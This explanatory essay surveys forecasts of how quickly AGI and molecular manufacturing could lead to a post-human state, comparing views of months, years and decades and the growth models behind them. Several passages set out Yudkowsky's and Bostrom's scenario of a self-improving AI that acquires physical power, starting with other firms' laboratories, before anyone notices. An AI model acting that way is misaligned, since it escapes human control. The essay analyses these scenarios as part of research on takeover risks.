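# How fast a post-human state could follow general AI and molecular manufacturing

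## What would have to happen, and in what order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Molecular manufacturing means building large products by guiding individual molecules into place. For about forty years, a small group of scientists, engineers and philosophers has argued that the two together could lead to a post-human state, in which beings with capacities far beyond any present human's are common or dominant. No one has built a molecular factory, and AI researchers disagree about how close today's systems are to AGI.

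The forecasters disagree most sharply about speed. Some expect the world to change beyond recognition within months of AGI, while others expect the change to take years or decades, or not to happen at all. They all count from the arrival of AGI, so these forecasts are separate from forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2080 could still expect a post-human world by 2081.

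### Origins of the idea

The argument about runaway machine intelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, since it applies equally whether a round of redesign takes an afternoon or ten years.

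Two decades later, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular manufacturing, a future technology that would handle atoms one by one. Drexler wrote that everything from flint axes to silicon chips belongs to an older "bulk" technology, which handles atoms in large, uncontrolled groups. His best evidence that finer control is possible was the living cell, where molecular machines called ribosomes already build proteins from coded instructions. In the book's foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that people could assemble vast numbers of molecular parts into intelligent machines. He thought that once such construction began, fifty years could bring more change than all the years since near-medieval times.

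The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected a much shorter transition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine woke up, we would be in the "Post-Human era". He admitted that he had only analogies to support this. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads, and he expected faster minds to outpace humans in a similar way.

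The transhumanists of the 1990s, a loose movement in favour of using technology to pass beyond human biological limits, took up both AI and nanotechnology. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More dates his early definition of "transhumanism" to 1990. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, held conferences where both technologies were discussed. According to the institute's *Nanotech and AI*, which of the two would come first was a question from the first conference on. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for one of these meetings. The paper named "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence" together as developments with implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans. An assembler is Drexler's molecular construction machine. *Nanotechnology and International Security*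 also contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences change the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Essentially all" cognitive work is a higher bar than "most" work. If AI could do nine-tenths of the thinking that goes into designing a factory, people might still have to do the last tenth before the factory could be built. The condition about cost matters too, since an AI chemist that costs more to run than a human chemist would change little. The definition covers only cognitive work, so AGI could arrive in a world with few capable robots.

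Sarma and colleagues also distinguish what AI can do from its deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. Long delays can separate these stages. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, and neither date should carry much weight now. The 69-year gap is still informative, although some of it may come from the survey's wording, because framing a question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

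Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong form, because a dog's mind that lived through a thousand years at high speed might never reach a single human insight. AGI would give its owners something like the weak form almost at once if they had enough computers to run many fast copies, but the strong form would take further invention.

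In its plainest sense, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level (AGI) to far beyond it (superintelligence). It may end long before anyone has built a molecular factory or altered a human body. Writers choose different start and end points, so a "one-year takeoff" is unclear unless they state them.

### What a molecular factory would do

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a factory that Drexler designed in 1992 and that exists only on paper. The factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules, then sort and orient them. Mill-like mechanisms would join the molecules into small parts, and manipulator arms would join those into larger ones. After ten stages, each using larger machines than the last, the factory would produce an object weighing about one kilogram and measuring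 about twenty centimetres. The cycle would take about an hour.

Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 for exactly this kind of construction. It now often refers to largely unrelated materials science and the making of very small devices, according to notes of a conversation with him published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015). The same notes treat "atomically precise manufacturing" as a rough synonym for the older term "molecular manufacturing". News of a nanoparticle coating is therefore not evidence of how close Drexler's factory is.

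### Three tests of a post-human state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the standard definition of the individual posthuman. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technological means. He lists three such capacities:

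- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as the understanding of music or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

One is enough. He concedes that other authors use the word very differently, and he has some sympathy with the view that it confuses more than it clarifies.

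Bostrom's definition describes a being, which is not enough for a forecast about the world. One person with a vastly enlarged memory would meet it even if everyone else went on as before. So would a superintelligent computer program, if a program can be a "being" in his sense, and Vinge's Post-Human era begins at about the time such a program exists. Someone who forecasts a post-human world within months may therefore be predicting only a fast takeoff. Three tests separate these possibilities.

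**Most thinking is done by non-biological minds.** If one running copy of an AI does as much thinking as one person, machines would do most of the thinking once more than about eight billion copies ran at the same time, or 800 million at ten times human speed. This would require a great many chips and power stations, but not molecular manufacturing or any change to human bodies.

**Ordinary people have capacities beyond today's human maximum.** This extends Bostrom's definition from one being to a population. In his sketch of how the change might feel from the inside, the early gains (a cured knee, better concentration, quicker recall) all fall within the natural human range. The posthuman capacities come later, in a passage about someone who has just turned 170. Because he defines posthumans by capacity, a person could qualify on the day of a treatment that made such a lifespan possible,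 though confirming the lifespan by observation would take many decades.

**Technology is close to physical limits.** These are limits that no engineering can remove, such as the strength of chemical bonds or the speed of light. In 1986, engineers were far from the limit on how finely matter can be arranged. By Drexler's count, a single transistor still held trillions of atoms. Chipmakers have since closed much of that gap in one narrow kind of product. Passing the test would require similar progress across technology as a whole.

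The three could come at very different times and in more than one order. Machines might do most of the world's thinking within a few years of AGI while people lived and died much as they do now. People might also refuse enhancement for generations, even if manufacturing had almost no room left to improve. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom lists whether human biology will be transformed and whether machines will overtake biological intelligence as separate questions about the long run.

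### The chain of stages

The fast scenario usually runs through five stages, and each is supposed to speed up the next.

1. AGI. Companies can buy the work of a competent researcher for the price of electricity and computer time, and can run as many copies as their computers will hold.
2. Superintelligence. AI does the research that improves AI, until it is far better than the best humans.
3. Working molecular manufacturing. Superhuman designers, with laboratories to test their designs, produce the first machines that build large objects to atomic specification.
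4. Mass replication of productive machinery. Factories build more factories, until the new industry rivals the old one in size.
5. Change in the beings themselves. Medicine, brain implants or wholly artificial bodies and minds carry people past the present human maximum, or artificial beings become the dominant ones.

The order is not strict. Molecular manufacturing could arrive before superintelligence, or even before AGI. The Foresight Institute credits *Engines of Creation* with the point that automated design systems could create molecular machines too complex for human designers, even if those systems lacked human-level intelligence. Minsky's foreword describes the reverse, with molecular machinery supplying the parts for thinking machines. If he was right, progress in either field could help advance the other, and the two stages would overlap.

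Molecular manufacturing is also the stage that a transition could most easily skip. Robots of ordinary size, built from steel, copper and silicon, could in principle staff the mines and plants that make more robots. This growth would be slower than Drexler's numbers imply, but it would not require a breakthrough in chemistry. A world could pass the first test this way, and perhaps the second. It is hard to see how it could pass the third, because bulk technology does not control where most atoms go.

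A transition that takes only months is harder to explain without superintelligence, because the design work for molecular machinery has to be done in weeks. On a slower schedule, a large population of human-level AIs might be able to do that work. Parts of the last stage don't require AGI. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence start from people: computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Bostrom's early overview *What is Transhumanism?* discusses mood-brightening drugs and gene therapies that would alter personality. Such changes could begin before AGI or run alongside every other stage, but forecasters who expect a fast transition mostly treat them as too slow to set its pace.

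### Doubling times, and two kinds of growth

Most of the dispute over whether a post-human state would follow in months, years or decades is about doubling times. A quantity with a continuous growth rate *g* doubles in a time of 0.693/*g*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase at that rate takes about 230 years. For the same increase to happen in one year, the doubling time would have to fall to about five weeks.

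Growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential. Drexler's best-known illustration, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It copies itself in a thousand seconds, about as quickly as a bacterium, so ten hours allow 36 doublings and one device becomes about 69 billion. In a variant from the same survey, copying takes under 15 minutes and yields trillions of devices in little more than ten hours. The results differ so much because small changes in doubling time compound. At 900 seconds a copy instead of 1,000, ten hours allow 40 doublings, and the final count is sixteen times as large. In both versions, growth stops when the replicators run out of the chemicals they feed on.

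In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this with exponential growth that starts at the same pace.

| Size relative to start | Exponential: months elapsed | Hyperbolic: months elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 21 |
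| 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 |

For the first year, nobody could tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth by size alone. The exponential then needs nine more years to reach a thousandfold increase, while the hyperbola needs less than one because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its tenth doubling takes about 17 hours. The doubling times of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on never add up to more than 24 months, so mathematically the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year.

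Real quantities do not become infinite, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes they would. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that some unmodelled limit must take over before the date when the curve becomes infinite. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a process for a while, during which the quantity may rise by many orders of magnitude. Ord also describes a kind of growth between exponential and hyperbolic. For example, successive doublings could take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with each time equal to twelve months divided by the doubling's place in the series. This growth keeps accelerating and eventually outruns every exponential, but the total time needed for the doublings increases without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

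Drexler's replicators would multiply only exponentially, because the billionth copy takes as long to make as the first. Self-improving AI is the usual candidate for hyperbolic growth, since a better AI might finish the next round of improvement sooner.

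## Three views: months, years or decades

Forecasts of the transition fall into three groups: months or less, years, and decades or never. They are hard to compare because few people forecast the interval from AGI to a post-human state. Those who expect months usually end their forecast when an AI has its own molecular technology. Those who expect years often ask how many decades of ordinary technical progress would fit into a single decade. On the slow side, most economists forecast national income over the next ten years, and many of them don't assume AGI at all. These differences explain part of the disagreement, but a large gap would remain even if everyone forecast the same interval.

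### Months or less

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) introduces self-improvement with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When *k* reached 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and it rose that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

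Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy. He uses the reactor to introduce two quantities that matter for AI: how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how long each round takes. If each improvement leads to less than one more of the same size, progress fizzles out. A value slightly above one gives steady growth, like that of the world economy. Growth becomes explosive when the value is well above one and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, on four premises:

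1. An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make them on computers that it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can reinvest the gains, round after round, until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into physical power, starting from the technology that exists at the time.

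Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence can keep improving comes mostly from evolution. Fossils show no sign that each gain in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last, even though natural selection works by blind mutation. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to speed up their own neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own software and hardware. The argument is suggestive, but Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to quantify, and improving intelligence might get harder for engineers even if it didn't for natural selection.

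Short rounds of improvement matter because gains compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent in an hour. An AI that reinvested the hourly gain for a year would end up with about 6,300 times what it started with. It would therefore improve its code for as long as it could before building a chip factory. Yudkowsky leaves open how long it would take to reach superintelligence, and mentions times from seconds to years.

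Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a fast takeoff, by his definition, AI passes from human level to radical superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his model as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

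Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it. Suppose effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls, and by a fixed amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

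Ordinary tools are far from the crossover. The guide gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes web search 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom thought that an AI around human level might be easy to improve, partly because it could read the whole internet and buy far more hardware. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. In the discussion below the guide, a reader objected that developers would use up such easy gains on the way to human level. Bostrom's point has aged badly, because developers have since trained language models on much of the internet, with enormous numbers of chips.

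The computers that train a large model can afterwards run many copies of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could have run about seven million "AI workers" with the abilities of GPT-5 in 2025, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If models of that size had the skill of top researchers, their owners could put millions of them to work without waiting for more chips.

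A superintelligence would still need some way to act on matter, and new industry normally takes years to build. Yudkowsky's answer, like Drexler's best evidence, starts with the ribosomes in living cells. Commercial laboratories already produce biological molecules to order within days. In his scenario, an AI that understands proteins well enough designs some that work as simple molecular machines, which existing firms make. Those machines build better ones, until the AI has a general molecular technology. The AI would need other people's laboratories at first, but it would not have to build mines or steelworks. Yudkowsky has since pointed to algae as proof that factories can be very small, because they are solar-powered cells a few thousandths of a millimetre across that copy themselves.

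Yudkowsky treated protein structure prediction as a problem that an AI would solve on its way to nanotechnology. AlphaFold, a specialised program, has since largely solved it, but no molecular factory has followed. The problem was easier than it looked in 2013, and designing a new machine that works is much harder than predicting the shape of a natural protein. The scenario's speed therefore depends heavily on how many rounds of laboratory testing the AI would need.

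People who expect a transition within months also expect the economy to look normal until very late, because an AI that improves its own software on existing computers adds nothing to the output of mines, power stations or car factories. Yudkowsky also expects a sharp threshold, above which an AI speeds up and below which it stalls unless people help. Few systems would spend long in between. Growth figures for the year before would therefore give little warning. *Superintelligence* says that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains that this was central to Bostrom's worry, because a takeoff of hours or days would leave existing institutions no time to respond.

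The idea of an unnoticed beginning is partly out of date. Yudkowsky imagined that the decisive AI might come from a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. AI is now a large and highly visible industry, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading companies' revenues have been growing four- to fivefold a year. Even so, a boom before AGI might be a poor guide to the period just after it. In 80,000 Hours' fast scenario, ten million digital researchers could be improving AI inside a data centre while daily life outside looked much the same.

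80,000 Hours reports that few people still think an overnight jump is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. Those who expect a fast takeoff now tend to talk about an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by a longer industrial explosion.

Yudkowsky may have changed his emphasis too. A commenter on the online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* credits Yudkowsky's 2025 book with dropping exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat. If so, he now relies less on one particular technology, but that doesn't mean he expects a slower takeoff. In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. This is advice about the timing people should choose, and it doesn't withdraw his earlier view of takeoff speed. But the pause would only be possible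 if people were still in control.

### Years

At Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean, they speed up the century after 1925 tenfold. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and astronauts reach the Moon in 1929. Their argument has four main premises:

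1. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, its research effort keeps growing far faster than theirs, even if software self-improvement never takes off.
2. More research effort produces more technology, despite diminishing returns.
3. Experiments and equipment slow progress down, but not to anything like today's pace.
4. AI and robots replace human labour in industry, so factories can build more factories without waiting for more workers.

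MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to match it. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the supply of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. In their conservative case, the largest training runs stop growing, better algorithms multiply effort by 2.5 a year, and new chips double it. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

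They then calculate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. With both effects in their model, effort has to rise about 600-fold over the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Even the conservative case supplies a thousand times that much effort.

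The argument's weak point is its allowance for experiments, which is assumed rather than measured. A shortage of equipment might only slow research, and more thinking could then make up for it. Or it might cap the pace of research, so that a billion more researchers would make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI would design much better experiments, find more in old data and replace some tests with simulations. They add that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development and particle physics lagged, and the total could still amount to a century's worth.

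That last reply answers their own question, whether society would face many upheavals at once, but it is less convincing for a post-human state. A hundred years of progress in mathematics would not extend anyone's healthy life. Giving ordinary people new capacities requires medicine, and molecular manufacturing requires laboratory chemistry. A forecast of a post-human state therefore depends on some of the fields that may speed up least.

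On this view, physical industry speeds up later than software. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots, but they think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill divide the expansion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then self-copying machinery takes over, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. In Yudkowsky's scenario, molecular machinery comes first and makes most of the older industry unnecessary. This difference in order explains much of the gap between forecasts of months and forecasts of years.

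The researcher Carl Shulman has made a similar case about industry in interviews since 2023. He argues that AI able to do the thinking would make robots extremely valuable. Car factories could switch to making robots, and each generation of robots would help build the next. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he expects people to do much of the early physical work, directed by AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes this view in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He predicts that such AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

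Amodei reached his tenfold figure by asking what extra intelligence can't speed up. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some necessary data don't exist yet, and clinical trials have to follow the law. He therefore expects AI to take longer than days to transform the world, but he doesn't think these obstacles would cancel most of the benefit, because a clever enough researcher finds ways around many of them. He runs a company that gains from high expectations, so his confidence should be discounted somewhat. But his reasoning covers the kind of slow, physical science that could lag behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's average. He thinks a human lifespan of about 150 years is possible, which would by itself meet the second test of a post-human state if ordinary people could have it.

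A transition of this length doesn't depend on AI improving its own software. An 80,000 Hours overview describes a camp, mostly people trained in economics, who doubt that software can drive an explosion by itself. They still expect one over 5 to 20 years, because AI earns money that pays for more chips and robots, which earn more money in turn. The overview cites Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts when AI can do 10 percent of economically important tasks, well before AGI. With the model's default settings, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen. A world that much richer would not necessarily be post-human, but someone could reject Yudkowsky's whole account of software and still expect enormous change within twenty years.

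### Decades or never

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and ways of working around them.

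Other sceptics start from economics, computer science or chemistry. The main premises of the slow view, which not every sceptic shares, are these:

1. Organisations absorb new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.
2. Much useful knowledge comes only from practice and experiment, so faster thinking does not bring it proportionally sooner.
3. People can keep control of AI and limit what it does.
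4. Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.
5. Molecular manufacturing may never work as Drexler described it.

The comparison with electricity may not hold for AGI. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, whereas a digital worker could take over an existing job with its existing software and instructions. For this reason, 80,000 Hours expects AI workers to spread far faster than earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

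This agreement leaves less room for the slow view in any forecast that starts from AGI, but doesn't rule it out. In another essay from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of capability would bring sudden effects. On their account, an AI that passed every test of cognitive work would still need years of trials before anyone let it run a hospital or a power grid.

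*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu multiplied three estimates: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (about 20 percent), the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years (about 23 percent), and the resulting reduction in the cost of doing them (roughly 14 percent). This gives a gain of about two-thirds of one percent over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

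Acemoglu's calculation is easy to check and usefully corrects the belief that impressive software must quickly make a country rich, but it has almost no bearing on the years after AGI. By definition, AGI could do essentially all cognitive tasks at a competitive cost, so both the share of tasks affected and the size of the savings would be very different. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace much of the gap between high and low growth estimates to whether AGI is expected. AI researchers expect it, while economists, with a few exceptions, do not. The low estimates they reviewed, of at most a few percent of extra output over a decade, also considered only AI models about as capable as GPT-4.

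A better defence of the slow view is that even after AGI arrives, extra thinking might achieve very little. Yudkowsky makes this case on his opponents' behalf and calls the outcome an "intelligence fizzle". On many problems in computer science, equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. Suppose that an AI's improvement equals the logarithm (to base 10) of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it improves by 3 units. If it adds those 3 units to its work, the improvement rises only to 3.0013, and another round changes almost nothing. In such a world, millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, and life would continue much as before for centuries.

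Some evidence suggests that returns are not that poor. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A small difference in ability can therefore have a large effect on output, but it doesn't follow that an AI could keep finding such improvements to itself. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord calls AI self-improvement uniquely dangerous and adds that it might not even work.

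Doubts about chemistry count most against the shortest forecasts. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that heat constantly jostles everything at the molecular scale, which favours the flexible, self-assembling machinery of living cells over Drexler's rigid parts. Yudkowsky's route begins with biology, so the objection applies mainly to its later steps, where the AI no longer relies on biology.

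*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* contains the usual reply that an AI could manage without Drexler's machines. It could combine engineered organisms with ordinary machinery, or simply build robotic factories that copy themselves. The essay's author, who admits to knowing little physics, thinks robotic factories alone would take a few years to become very large. One commenter doubts that the first superhuman AIs could design even these alternatives on the chips available to them. The AIs might first have to build much more computing hardware, which could take many years.

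If the essay is right about robotic factories, the failure of molecular manufacturing would lengthen a forecast from months to years, not decades. The resulting world would probably still fail the third test of a post-human state, which requires technology close to physical limits.

### Fast growth without a sudden jump

The economist Robin Hanson doesn't fit any of the three groups. He argued about takeoff with Yudkowsky in blog posts that began in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. A collected volume includes the posts and a transcript of the 2011 meeting. Hanson expects growth that almost any other economist would consider impossible. In work from the 1990s he modelled an economy in which owners of computers can run software copies of human brains as workers. Companies can then buy as much labour as they want, just as they buy machinery. The whole economy doubles in between a month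 and a year, and at one doubling a month it grows about a thousandfold in ten months.

Hanson rejects the idea that one AI project could leap ahead of everyone else. As Yudkowsky reconstructs his view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny share of the world's progress in computer science, just as no single company does now. AIs would take over a growing part of the world's work, and growth would speed up gradually and in public. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson has not confirmed this summary, but it agrees with objections that *Superintelligence 6* reports. In his review of Bostrom's book, Hanson again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He has also asked why the argument for an intelligence explosion wouldn't apply to earlier tools that help improve themselves. His example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's plan to use computers to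 build ever better tools for computer work.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's model leaves out minds smarter than any human, which are the main reason to expect an explosion. He also thought nobody knows enough to give a range as narrow as a month to a year. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how much faster a world with superhuman minds might grow than Hanson estimated.

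Their dispute is about both how fast the world changes and whether the change starts in one place, but these are separate questions. A single project could reach superintelligence in a week and then wait ten years for factories, so a sudden local jump need not produce a fast transition. Thousands of competing firms could also transform the world within a year without any getting far ahead. Where the change starts strongly affects who holds power and how much warning everyone else gets. It affects the length of the transition only if a lone project can do something the wider economy can't, such as keep its discoveries to itself or ignore rules that slow its rivals.

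### What the evidence has to settle

The three views part on six questions.

1. Can AI keep improving itself on the chips that already exist? Yudkowsky's forecast needs large gains in every round. MacAskill and Moorhouse's needs only a continued fall in the cost of running AI and a growing supply of chips. The returns that researchers have had from past work on algorithms are the closest evidence.
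2. Can anyone build molecular factories, and how many rounds of laboratory work would it take? A forecast of months allows time for very few slow experiments. Results from protein design and from attempts to position single molecules bear on this more directly than general arguments about intelligence.
3. How quickly can robots and ordinary factories copy themselves? If molecular manufacturing is late or impossible, this sets the pace of physical change. The answer depends on the time that it takes to build mines, power plants, chip factories and the robots themselves.
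4. Do a few slow tasks hold back all the rest? Clinical trials and the growth of living things could have this effect even if AI did everything else at once.
5. Would people and governments adopt AGI at the pace of electricity, or much faster, or would they deliberately delay it? Most of the fast forecasts assume that nobody succeeds in slowing the process down.
6. Once production is abundant, how much longer would it take for the beings themselves to change? The answer depends on how quickly medicine advances and on how many people want what it offers.

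## How fast could AI improve itself through software alone?

The shortest forecasts depend on AI continuing to improve on existing chips, because new chip factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining speed-up in AI progress on a fixed stock of computers, through better training methods, network designs and data. Each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one, but also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Bostrom represented these effects in his equation as optimisation power and recalcitrance, but didn't measure either. Economists use a more exact version, with terms that researchers can try to estimate from the history of AI.

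### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how human researchers advance technology:

rate of improvement = δ × (researchers)^λ × (technology)^(1−β)

Ord explains the terms and shows how later authors adapted them to AI. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth rate falls by about 29 percent each time technology doubles.

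For AI, "technology" becomes software efficiency, the amount of research labour that a given amount of computing can supply. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers equals compute multiplied by software efficiency. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × (compute)^λ × (efficiency)^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the type of growth depends on the last exponent. Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. It is exponential if λ and β are equal, and slower than exponential if β is greater.

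If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71, so growth becomes 7 percent faster. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by only 1.32, and growth becomes 7 percent slower. Both cases in the table start with an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
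|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Ratio, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Months to a thousandfold gain | 45 | 84 |
| Months to a millionfold gain | 67 | 251 |

The letter *r* has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Others, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. From here on, "returns" means the ratio λ/β.

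Passing the threshold doesn't by itself produce a transition in months. Even the hyperbolic case in the table takes almost four years to reach a thousandfold gain. A big jump in research labour at the start can matter more. Eth and Davidson expect one because companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and that existing data centres could give each of them the equivalent of 100 assistants.

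If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research labour would make progress 16 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At 16 times that pace, efficiency would first double in 16 days and would rise a thousandfold in about four months. If λ is 0.4, the same thousandfold gain would take about a year and a half, even though growth would be slowing throughout. This arithmetic alone can produce the shortest forecasts, but it leaves out the time and computing that experiments and training need.

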